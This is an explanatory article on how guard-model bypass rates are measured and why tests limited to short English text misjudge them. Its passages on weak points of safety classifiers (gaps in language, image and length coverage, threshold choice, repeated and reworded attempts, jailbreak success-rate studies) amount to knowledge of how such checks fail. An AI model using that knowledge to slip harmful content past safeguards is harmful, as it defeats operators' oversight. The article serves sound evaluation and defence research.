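# How Text-Only, English and Short-Input Tests Limit What Is Known About Guard-Model Bypass Rates

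## What a guard model is and how a bypass study works

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the main AI model, that labels an input or output as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents run a guard alongside the main model because the main model sometimes fails to refuse harmful requests despite its training, and because engineers can retune a separate classifier without changing the rest of the system. A bypass is a harmful input or output that the guard labels safe, and the bypass rate is the share of harmful items in a given test that are bypasses.

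Researchers have measured most bypass rates on short passages of English text, but the systems in daily use also receive photographs, messages in dozens of languages and long documents. A guard that misses 5% of short English items may miss a much larger share of other inputs, or a smaller one, and we can't tell which from the 5% figure alone.

### Before the main model, after it, or both

A guard can sit in front of the main model and read the user's request before the model responds, or sit behind it and read the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls the first task prompt moderation (is the request unsafe?) and the second response moderation (is the answer unsafe, given the request?). In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced an early and much-copied guard from Meta, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) separated the two tasks because, they argued, users mostly ask for information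 and assistants mostly supply it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe but the answer isn't, so a guard that reads only requests can't catch the problem.

The operator decides what happens after an unsafe verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own input-only guard, mentions blocking the request, logging it, routing it elsewhere or escalating it. Output guards also have a timing problem, because many chatbots display an answer while still producing it. Alibaba's Qwen Team therefore built two versions of its guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). One reads the finished answer, and the other scores each new piece of text as it appears so that the system can stop partway.

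AI agents use software tools as well as talk, so a guard has more places to check. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* lists four: the user's input, the action the agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. A web page that an agent fetches is content returned by a tool, so the guard never checks it if the operator has switched on only the input check.

Operators also use guards in sequence. In its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable guards, OpenAI explains that its internal guard is too slow to run on all content. Smaller, faster classifiers select what the slower guard reviews, and the review sometimes happens after the user has received the answer. Content the classifiers don't select never reaches the slower guard, which is one reason a guard's errors differ from those of the whole system.

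### From a score to a verdict

Most recent guards are language models with a narrow task, and their input includes more than the message under review. Llama Guard's input has four parts: a policy that lists and describes the forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required format of the reply. Because the verdict depends on the policy, the same text can be unsafe under one policy and safe under another.

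Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a whole common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. In Llama Guard's vocabulary "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, and the guard's reply must begin with one of them. That makes it easy to extract a score. Before a model writes a token it assigns every candidate a raw number, *z*, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the formula that turns the two relevant numbers into a probability:

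$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The verdict is "unsafe" if this probability is at or above a chosen threshold, and "safe" otherwise. If the raw numbers are 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the formula gives about 0.27. The guard would then let the item through at a threshold of 0.5 but flag it at 0.25.

Commercial products let customers set the threshold. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes three options: filtering content of low severity and above, medium and above, or high only. Qwen3Guard offers coarser control through a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

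### Counting the errors

Suppose a test holds 200 items, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, and a guard scores each of them once. The numbers below are invented.

| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled unsafe | 94 | 80 | 55 |
| Harmful, labelled safe (bypasses) | 6 | 20 | 45 |
| Harmless, labelled unsafe (false alarms) | 35 | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless, labelled safe | 65 | 90 | 98 |
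| Unsafe recall | 94% | 80% | 55% |
| Bypass rate | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 35% | 10% | 2% |
| Precision | 73% | 89% | 96% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

In the middle column, the guard labels 80 of the 100 truly unsafe items unsafe, so its unsafe recall is 80%. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe items it misses, 20%, so the two always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard labels unsafe, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of items labeled unsafe that are truly unsafe, 80 out of 90, or 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the unsafe class, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or 0.84.

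Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. F1 is a poor guide to this trade-off, because it barely changes between the first two columns while the bypass rate more than triples. Precision is also limited, because it depends on how common harmful items are. If the guard receives 10,000 harmless items instead of 100, with the threshold still at 0.5, it raises 1,000 false alarms alongside the 80 correct ones. Precision falls to about 7%, but recall and the false positive rate don't change.

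Real guards show the same trade-off. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts. When Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label was counted as safe, the guard caught 46.75% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 89.12%. When the label was counted as unsafe, recall rose to 83.97% and precision fell to 68.79%. That one change cut the bypass rate from 53% to 16% and moved the guard from tenth place to first. The paper's full table of verdicts implies that, with the label counted as unsafe, the guard also flagged about 46% of the prompts labelled safe.

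The customary threshold is 0.5, for no deep reason. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, found that the F1 of two well-known guards peaked at a threshold near 0.1. Changing the threshold hardly affected a general-purpose model used as a guard. The paper's main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over every threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. That is sensible for ranking guards, but it doesn't give a bypass rate.

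Operators usually can't tolerate many false alarms, and some guards perform much worse under that constraint. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Because 99.8% of the guard's scores were zero or one, there was almost no room to adjust the decision threshold, and when the permitted false positive rate dropped to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A bypass rate is therefore incomplete without the false positive rate at which it was measured.

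### The steps of a bypass study

A bypass study begins with a set of harmful requests, usually from public collections. Harsh and colleagues combined four of these collections and dropped categories outside their definition of safety, such as copyright and cybercrime. The choice of collection can greatly affect the measured bypass rate. Qwen3Guard caught all 103 items they kept from HarmBench, a bypass rate of zero, but missed 45% of the 154 they kept from StrongREJECT.

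The test set also needs harmless prompts, preferably ones that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* stresses that journalists, lawyers and people seeking help use much of the same vocabulary as people who intend harm, so a guard that reacts to words alone seems to perform well unless the test includes their prompts. All the safe prompts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues came from one of the four collections, a limitation they acknowledge.

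Next, the researchers vary the form of the requests while keeping the meaning the same. They may reword a request, translate it, present it as an image or place it within a longer document. If the verdict changes, the form is the likely cause. Tasawong and colleagues translated 600 English prompt-and-response pairs into seven Southeast Asian languages, so every translated item has a matching English version. Harsh and colleagues used existing prompts without varying them, so they measured rates only for those wordings.

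The researchers then run the test with the guard's version, policy text and threshold fixed. Guards sometimes return no usable label, and how a study counts these errors deserves more attention than it gets. Harsh and colleagues left them out of the count, which is defensible in a benchmark, but a live system has to either block the item or let it through.

Researchers must also decide which items are harmful. Tasawong and colleagues asked four people to label each item in the part of their test that covers requests for culturally harmful content, and took the majority view. They labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive", then counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. Automatic labels are cheaper, and Harsh and colleagues used them for the largest of their four collections, calling a prompt unsafe if an existing tool gave it a toxicity score above 0.5.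 When they tried other cut-offs, Qwen3Guard's bypass rate was 29% at 0.3 and 8% at 0.7. The guard's verdicts were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the definition of a harmful prompt.

Some studies also check whether the main model's answer was harmful, often with a second AI model as the judge. The Qwen Team did this when it used its guard, Qwen3Guard, to train a small chat model. It used two other judges instead of Qwen3Guard, because a model trained to satisfy a guard may learn what that guard misses. Before the training, one judge rated 47.5% of the chat model's answers safe and the other 64.7%. That 17-point gap is larger than many of the differences between guards that such studies try to measure.

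Researchers can recheck the labels after the run. Astroware AI reviewed its guard's remaining failures and concluded that most of them were errors in the benchmarks' labels. That may well be right, since public test sets contain mistakes, but the developer was evaluating its own product. Reviewing only the failures can also only raise the score, because it never finds harmful items that both the benchmark and the guard wrongly called safe.

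The last step is to divide the number of bypasses by the number of harmful items, which gives the bypass rate. Across the 14 guards in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, this rate ranged from 15.9% to 84.2%.

### Text only, English only, short

Any such figure covers the kinds of input that went into the test, and three restrictions come up again and again.

A text-only test leaves out images, such as a tenant's photograph of a letter from the landlord. Some guards accept images. *ProGuard* (2025) names several, but criticizes their categories and training data because they still lean towards text. Other guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard, accept only text.

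An English-only test leaves out messages in other languages, such as a question in Swahili about when a clinic opens. Tasawong and colleagues describe most guard evaluations as centred on English. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, an undated page on the company's commercial filter, lists eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested the filter, and Swahili is not among them. Microsoft says the filter can work in many other languages but that quality varies, and it tells customers to do their own testing. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in Swahili and 13 other languages, but it used general-knowledge questions in a chat setting, which it notes does not directly test classification.

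A short-input test leaves out long inputs, such as a 60-page report that a user attaches and wants summarised. The text-only, English and short-input restrictions are independent, and a single input can fall outside all three, as a scanned 60-page report in Swahili does.

Studies measure length in different units, such as words, pages, characters or tokens. The number of tokens per word depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers usually break text into more pieces when its language was rare in the data used to build them, so a Swahili message can take up more tokens than its English translation. As a rough estimate for English, assuming 500 words to a page and 1.3 tokens to a word, the 60-page report is 30,000 words, or 39,000 tokens. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold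 both the policy text and the conversation, so the report is more than nine times too long for it. Microsoft's filter has a default limit of 10,000 characters per request, and Microsoft advises splitting anything longer. At six characters a word, including spaces, the report would be split into 18 pieces, each with its own verdict.

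## What a bypass rate estimates

A bypass rate of 20% on 100 harmful test items describes only those items. Operators mainly want to know how the guard will handle the harmful requests that arrive next month, which they have to infer from the test results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an inference needs. The paper is about attack success rates, which count harmful answers from a whole system, but its framework applies equally well to a guard's bypass rate.

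### Estimates and estimands

They use the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe only the patients in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment because of those figures is using the 65% to estimate the survival rate in a wider group of patients. That wider rate is the estimand, meaning the quantity in a defined population that the researchers want their result to estimate.

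For attacks on AI systems, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by three things. The success criteria define exactly what behaviour counts as a success for the attacker. The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests are in the population and how common each is. The conditions cover the rest, including the system's settings, what the attacker knows and how many tries they get. A real test only approximates the first two, because a judge (a person or another AI model) makes some errors in applying the success criteria, and a finite list of prompts represents the goal distribution.

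For a guard that gives one verdict per item, the estimand *β* and its estimate are

$$\beta = P_{X \sim D}(\text{guard labels } X \text{ safe}), \qquad \hat{\beta} = \frac{b}{n}$$

where *D* is the distribution of truly harmful inputs, *n* is the number of harmful items in the test and *b* is the number of bypasses. The guard's threshold is one of the conditions. The invented guard in the previous section, with bypass rates of 6%, 20% and 45% at three thresholds, therefore has three estimands, and none of the three figures is more correct than the others.

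### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are worth comparing if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are comparable. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mistake in a well-known study of attacks on a Llama 2 chat model. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method may still be better, but these rates can't establish that because they were measured differently. For the new method, the study's researchers generated 392 answers to each request and had a scoring model choose one to judge, while the older method got only one answer per request. If a request has a 1%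 chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one.

Repetition alone can produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary a lot, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. The requests came from an earlier comparison in which the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

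Measurement validity means that the test accurately measures the estimand. A test using the same 160 requests falls short of this because many of them aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten in the "political activities" category against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering them would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. A guard that flagged only the clear violation would have a measured bypass rate of 90% on these ten requests, but two of its nine recorded bypasses would be correct verdicts and the other seven would be debatable.

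### The guard's rate and the system's rate

Now take an invented system whose guard reads only the input. An operator sends it 100 harmful requests. The guard flags 60 and misses 40. The main model refuses 35 of those 40 and gives harmful answers to the other 5. The guard's bypass rate is 40% and the system's attack success rate is 5%. The two are related as follows:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{guard misses}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{guard misses}) = 0.40 \times 0.125 = 0.05$$

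The 12.5% is the main model's failure rate on the requests the guard missed, which can't be measured by testing the main model alone. Suppose the main model, given all 100 requests without a guard, answers 10 of them harmfully. Multiplying 40% by 10% predicts 4 harmful answers from the combined system. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on how many of those 10 requests the guard also misses.

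Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this kind of prediction on a stack of seven safeguards, one of them a guard model. The attack success rate predicted from separate tests of the safeguards was lower than the rate measured on the assembled stack in every case where the experiment could distinguish the two. The predicted rate of refusing harmless requests was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%.

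The gap between a guard's rate and a system's rate can be large. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached guards to a simulated household robot, gave it harmful instructions, and recorded both how often the guard failed to step in and how often the harm actually happened. With no guard, harm followed 47.74% of the time. The averages for three of the guards, all reading text only, were:

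| Guard | Bypass rate | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the instruction | 40.00% | 20.10% |
| AgentSpec, checking each action | 80.47% | 35.55% |
| RoboGuard, checking the plan | 82.05% | 23.85% |

RoboGuard's bypass rate was twice Llama Guard's, but their harm rates were less than four points apart, while AgentSpec and RoboGuard had almost the same bypass rate and harm rates nearly 12 points apart. One reason bypass and harm rates differ is that robots often fail to carry out instructions that get past the guard. The paper also cites the fact that RoboGuard sends rejected plans back for another attempt. That explanation is a little puzzling, since the paper defines a bypass as an episode in which the guard never intervenes.

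Inconsistent names make these quantities easy to confuse. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, keep them apart, using "pass guardrail rate" for the guard and "attack success rate" for the system, where an attack succeeds only if it defeats both the guard and the main model. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a "defence success rate" of 94.05%, which is the share of attacks that the guard catches, so the bypass rate is 5.95%. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), "ASR", the usual abbreviation for attack success rate, stands for "attack safety rate", the share of unsafe prompts that the main model itself blocks. A high ASR is good news there and bad news almost everywhere else. In the invented example, the four names give four very different numbers:

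| Name | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pass guardrail rate | Requests the guard misses | 40% |
| Defence success rate | Requests the guard catches | 60% |
| Attack success rate | Harmful answers from the whole system | 5% |
| Attack safety rate | Requests the main model refuses when tested alone | 90% |

Many published attack success rates come from tests of the main model alone, which would give 10% in the example. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that such tests may have overestimated how well attacks work in practice, because at least one safety filter could detect nearly every attack they tried. The system's 5% also doesn't measure how much the guard contributed, since the main model might have refused most of the 60 flagged requests anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a guard's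 own share of a system's refusals could be any of those three figures.

A system's rate also depends on a judge of the answers, which a guard's rate doesn't. If *α* is the true attack success rate, the judge's expected figure is

$$E(\text{measured rate}) = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 90% of the second's, with false positive rates of 16% and 30%. The whole 14-point difference comes from the judge.

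The choice of judge has produced far bigger differences than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three models. A judge that looked only for stock phrases of refusal counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answer was counted 4, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses selected from one of the models and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English. On its own, the 96.0% would suggest that safety training had almost entirely failed in those languages.

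### A user who keeps trying

Neither the 40% nor the 5% is the chance that a persistent user eventually gets a harmful answer. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The system is equally strong on every attempt. The 63% is higher because it is a rate per request, and a request counts as a success if any of its attempts succeeds.

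Independence is a strong assumption, mainly because some requests get through much more easily than others. All four rows below have an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How the 1% is spread over requests | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 63% |
| Half have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
| One in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 10% |
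| One in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% |

The last row may be roughly accurate for a guard that receives the same text repeatedly. With fixed settings, the guard's score should barely change, so it will nearly always flag a text it has flagged before. The user has to change the text to get a new chance of getting past the guard. A main model that picks its words partly at random gives the user a new chance each time, even when the request stays the same.

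The experiments suggest that real systems fall between the extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran repeated attacks with 100 harmful requests and estimated that the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in success. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control a model's randomness and found that the average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most of them. But as randomness increased, more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one. This raised the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers, a change that a single-attempt rate can't reveal.

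The formula can also give too low a figure because it assumes that users learn nothing from failure. A real user can read a refusal and reword the request, which may improve the odds with each attempt. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, assigns separate estimands to single attempts, repeated attempts and multi-turn conversations. It recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting results both per attempt and cumulatively.

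Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful has, by the same formula, a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 harmless answers. This makes one of Nguyen and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They put 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, and their stricter judge counted a success for half the requests, compared with none in the baseline run. Some of that increase is probably real, since a model that refuses once may not refuse every time. But the answers included incoherent and irrelevant text, and the study didn't check the judge against independent labels.

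### Which inputs belong to the population

The distribution *D* in the definition of a bypass rate covers more than the topics of harmful requests. Every input also has a modality (text, image or both), a language and a length, and a guard may respond differently to each. One class of inputs, such as short English text or long Hindi text with an image, is a stratum, and each stratum *h* has its own bypass rate:

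$$\beta_h = P(\text{guard labels } X \text{ safe} \mid X \text{ is harmful and belongs to } h)$$

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) divides a population, such as all the customer-support conversations a system handled in a given period, into groups of known size and defines a separate estimand for each group.

Suppose a guard misses 5% of harmful short English texts and 40% of all other harmful inputs, and a product's harmful inputs are split evenly between the two groups. The product's overall bypass rate is then 22.5%. A perfect study of short English text would correctly report 5% for those inputs. Calling that figure "the guard's bypass rate" and applying it to this product would be a mistake, because the product's overall rate is a different estimand. The 5% figure would be right for a product that accepts only short English text.

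This also means that a narrow study gives a biased estimate of the broad rate, rather than a rough one. Rough estimates of a 22.5% rate might come out at 19% or 26%, but repeated studies would scatter around the true value, whereas repeated studies of short English text scatter around 5%.

Comparing strata is harder than measuring one, because the test items may differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if the requests in one category of harm are blunt and those in another are subtle, a difference in success rates may reflect only how the requests were written. The same applies to a blunt English test set and a subtle Swahili one. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for requests that represent what users actually send, because the difference then exists in real use, whatever its cause.

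Running the same procedure everywhere does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing children's scores on a validated intelligence test is meaningless if some of them don't speak the test's language. To measure toxic speech in Canada, they would use one definition for English and French but a separate procedure for each language.

### More items, or other items

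Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and its estimand that arises because a test contains some items and not others. It shrinks as the test grows. For *n* independent harmful items drawn at random from the population, the standard error of a bypass rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\beta}(1 - \hat{\beta})}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. If a guard misses 20 of 400 harmful short English texts, its estimated bypass rate is 5%, with an interval from 2.9% to 7.1%. With 40,000 texts and the same 5%, the interval runs from 4.8% to 5.2%. Multiplying the number of items by 100 makes the interval ten times narrower.

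The items have to be new requests for this to work. Twenty rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, as the 69% figure from Alotaibi and Ahmed suggests, so 400 items reworded from 20 requests contain much less information than 400 separate requests. The guard's training data must also exclude the items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of psychological testing to machine learning, lists this independence among the conditions for generalising from a benchmark score.

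Testing a guard model on every request in a collection still leaves some sampling error. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), a paper on statistical method, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. The first is observing only part of a finite collection, and the second is that the collection is itself a sample from something larger. A researcher who tests 400 of a collection's 1,000 requests faces both. Testing the remaining 600 removes the first, but the 1,000 requests are still only a sample of those that people could write.

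A coverage gap is a kind of input that the test never included or that the guard never receives. Adding more items of the kinds already in the test does not close it. In the example with a true overall rate of 22.5%, going from 400 short English texts to 40,000 narrows the confidence interval around 5% but leaves the estimate as far from 22.5% as before. The larger study might even do more harm, because an interval of 4.8% to 5.2% looks more trustworthy. Confidence intervals measure only sampling error, so they don't account for a missing stratum.

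A few test items of a kind the test lacks can improve what is known about bypass rates more than thousands of additional items like those already in it. If researchers drew 50 harmful Swahili messages at random from those that users send, and the guard missed 20, its estimated bypass rate for Swahili would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. That interval is wide, but it would rule out a rate as low as 5%.

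## What published guard evaluations have tested

Seven recent guard evaluations show how far published tests go beyond short English text. Three of them compare existing guards. Young (2025) ran ten downloadable guards on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 guards on 79,331 prompts and presented their benchmark at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated article by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers 7,232 prompts. The company made it in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several guards in the comparison, but states that it did the analysis independently.

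The other four evaluations each introduce new guards and compare them with older ones. *Safety Reconstructed* presents LLaDA-Guard, which checks whether a text is easier to reconstruct under the label "safe" or the label "unsafe". *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard for text, images and speech. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents small, fast guards that also find personal data. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that is attached to the main model and uses the model's internal signals.

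In the table, "not reported" means that the description of the test items gives no figure.

| Evaluation | Input types | Languages | Typical and longest input | Test items | Harmless items | Limits the authors state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Text | English | Not reported | 1,445 | 510 | English only; single messages; no commercial guards; few new prompts |
| Harsh and colleagues | Text | English | Not reported | 79,331 | 35,938 | English only; prompts only; all harmless items from one collection |
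| Artificial Analysis | Text | Not reported | Not reported | 7,232 | Yes, total not reported | Prompts only; calls for tests with conversations, images, audio and video |
| *Safety Reconstructed* | Text | English | Not reported; one extra test adds filler | Total not reported | Yes, total not reported | No other languages, input types or custom policies |
| Avinash and colleagues | Text, images, speech | English speech; text not reported | Not reported | 20,023 | 15,666 | Too little varied data on prompt injection, and none with images |
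| Minko and colleagues | Text | 17 in one collection; others not reported | Not reported | Not reported for safety | Yes, total not reported | Weaker on answers and on other languages; fixed limit on input length |
| Lin and colleagues | Text, images with text | Up to 17 | Not reported for detection; 2,048 to 8,192 tokens for speed | Not reported | Yes, total not reported | Fixed attack collections; no attackers who adapt over several turns |

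The length column has the fewest entries. The claim that guard tests use short inputs is inferred from the sources of the test items, though the inference is probably safe. ToxicChat, for example, consists of messages that people typed into a public chatbot demo, and XSTest consists of 450 hand-written prompts, so neither is likely to contain a 60-page report.

Young's breakdown by source adds up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total. Artificial Analysis used 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, but only about 7% of that collection is toxic, so a bypass rate depends on roughly 360 of them.

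All seven evaluations include harmless items, but the share of them that a guard flags depends heavily on which items are chosen. The versions of PGuard that Lin and colleagues tested flagged under 0.6% of requests from Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions, but 7% to 10% of those from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

Some of the evaluations also don't give a bypass rate. Lin and colleagues, Minko and colleagues and *Safety Reconstructed* rely mainly on F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, so recall *R* can lie anywhere in this range:

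$$\frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} \le R \le 1$$

The best-scoring version of PGuard averaged an F1 of 0.802 across the eight main collections of requests with images. A single test with that F1 could have a bypass rate anywhere from 0% to 33%.

### Long inputs in speed tests

Lin and colleagues ran PGuard on fairly long inputs of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They sent 256 requests at each length to the main model with and without the guard, repeated this over four rounds, and timed the answers. The guard delayed the first token of an answer by at most 3.56%. They didn't score the guard's verdicts on these requests, so the test gives no bypass rate. The longest inputs were also only about 13 pages by the rough conversion used earlier, a fifth of the length of the 60-page report.

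Artificial Analysis also chose the 450 prompts in its speed test to cover a range of lengths, but it doesn't break down detection results by length.

*Safety Reconstructed* comes closest to testing detection on longer inputs. It puts the decisive phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and adds increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several older guards did worse when the phrase came early in a longer prompt. The paper gives prompt lengths only in charts, and it tests filler rather than real documents.

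### What a guard accepts and what its developers tested

A guard can accept an input, meaning that it processes the input and returns a verdict, without detecting harm in it. For example, a guard that labelled every Swahili message safe would accept Swahili, but its bypass rate in that language would be 100%. A guard may also miss harm in long inputs that fit in its context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If a long report fits, the operator doesn't have to split it, but the guard may still miss a harmful paragraph on page 40.

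Minko and colleagues built their two smaller guards on a language model that supports more than 100 languages. Their safety tests include one multilingual collection, PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, so more than 80 of the supported languages have no safety test. The results combine the 17 into one score for prompts and one for answers. The researchers also made a Russian test of 1,810 items, but it measures how well the guards find names, addresses and other personal data, not how well they detect harmful requests.

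Lin and colleagues tested much more of the range of inputs their guard accepts. They used eight collections that pair images with text, two multilingual text collections covering 17 and 12 languages, and one collection of images with text in ten languages. The last is the only test in the table that combines images with several languages. But they give only one score for each collection, so the average could hide a language in which the guard does badly.

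The researchers also had to set separate thresholds for text and images. In one version of PGuard, the thresholds for categories of crime range from 39% to 86% for text requests and from 10% to 11% for requests with images. An operator who ran the same guard on images with the text thresholds would get a different bypass rate from the one the researchers measured.

Avinash and colleagues say their guard covers text, images and speech in four areas, which are toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (instructions planted in an input to override the system's own). The test has 8,527 text items and 2,983 images, but none of the images concern prompt injection. The researchers also left out every image that came with separate text, so the test doesn't cover cases where a user uploads a photograph and types a question about it. The 8,513 speech items are synthetic readings of the text items,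 so they test whether the guard handles audio but add almost no new content.

### Why the tests stay narrow

Researchers reuse a few public collections, mostly in English. ToxicChat supplies items to four of the seven evaluations, and XSTest, StrongREJECT, BeaverTails and the WildGuard test set each supply items to three. The evaluations are therefore far from independent samples of harmful requests. Some collections have also become too easy to distinguish good guards from better ones. Lin and colleagues report StrongREJECT scores for 14 guards and guard versions, all with an F1 of at least 0.97.

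Public prompts can also end up in a guard's training data. To check for this, Young wrote 145 new prompts and analysed them separately from the 1,300 public ones. Because the new set was small, its margin of error was about 8 percentage points either way, compared with 2.6 points for the full set.

New test items are expensive because people must label them, and a test in ten languages needs people who can judge harm in all ten. Reusing old labels is cheaper, but they may be wrong. Avinash and colleagues used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to recheck the labels on the text and images they had collected, and its labels differed from about 21% of the originals. For text, it changed 9,738 labels from violation to acceptable and 341 the other way. The researchers checked only samples of these changes, so the new labels may also contain errors. Even so, a difference that large is a reason to question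 any bypass rate that depends on the original labels.

Suitable data and competing guards are scarce for images and speech. Avinash and colleagues report that there are no public audio safety datasets and few public examples of prompt injection in images. They describe existing guards as almost exclusively text-based, which leaves the developer of a multimodal guard with little to compare it against. Lin and colleagues faced the same problem, comparing PGuard with eight other guards on general text requests but only three on requests with images and one on the answers to those requests.

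Developers also reuse tests to compare their results with earlier papers. A developer who wants to show that a new guard beats an older one will naturally use the tests on which the older one has published scores, and each paper that does this makes it harder for later papers to use different tests. Lin and colleagues followed the evaluation settings of Qwen3Guard and of WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI. *Safety Reconstructed* also uses WildGuard's method of selecting items from one collection, but keeps only 1,000 of those items to reduce the cost of the evaluation.

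Legal terms restrict the choice of guards as well. Young left out commercial moderation services because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

### What narrow tests do well

When several guards judge the same English prompts, differences between their scores can't come from differences between the prompts. This makes small differences easier to detect. Young used McNemar's test, a standard statistical method that considers only the items on which two guards disagree:

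$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Here *b* is the number of items that only the first guard gets right, and *c* is the number that only the second gets right. Suppose that, on 1,000 items, both guards are right on 800, only the first on 60, only the second on 30, and neither on 110. The first guard's accuracy is 86% and the second's is 83%. The formula gives 900/90 = 10, above 3.84, the usual cut-off for a statistically significant difference. If researchers had tested each guard on a separate set of 1,000 items and found the same accuracies, the comparable figure would be about 3.4, below the cut-off.

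A fixed test also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Young reran five guards on all 1,445 prompts with seven instruction templates, so any change in a guard's accuracy had to come from the template or slight randomness in the guard's replies.

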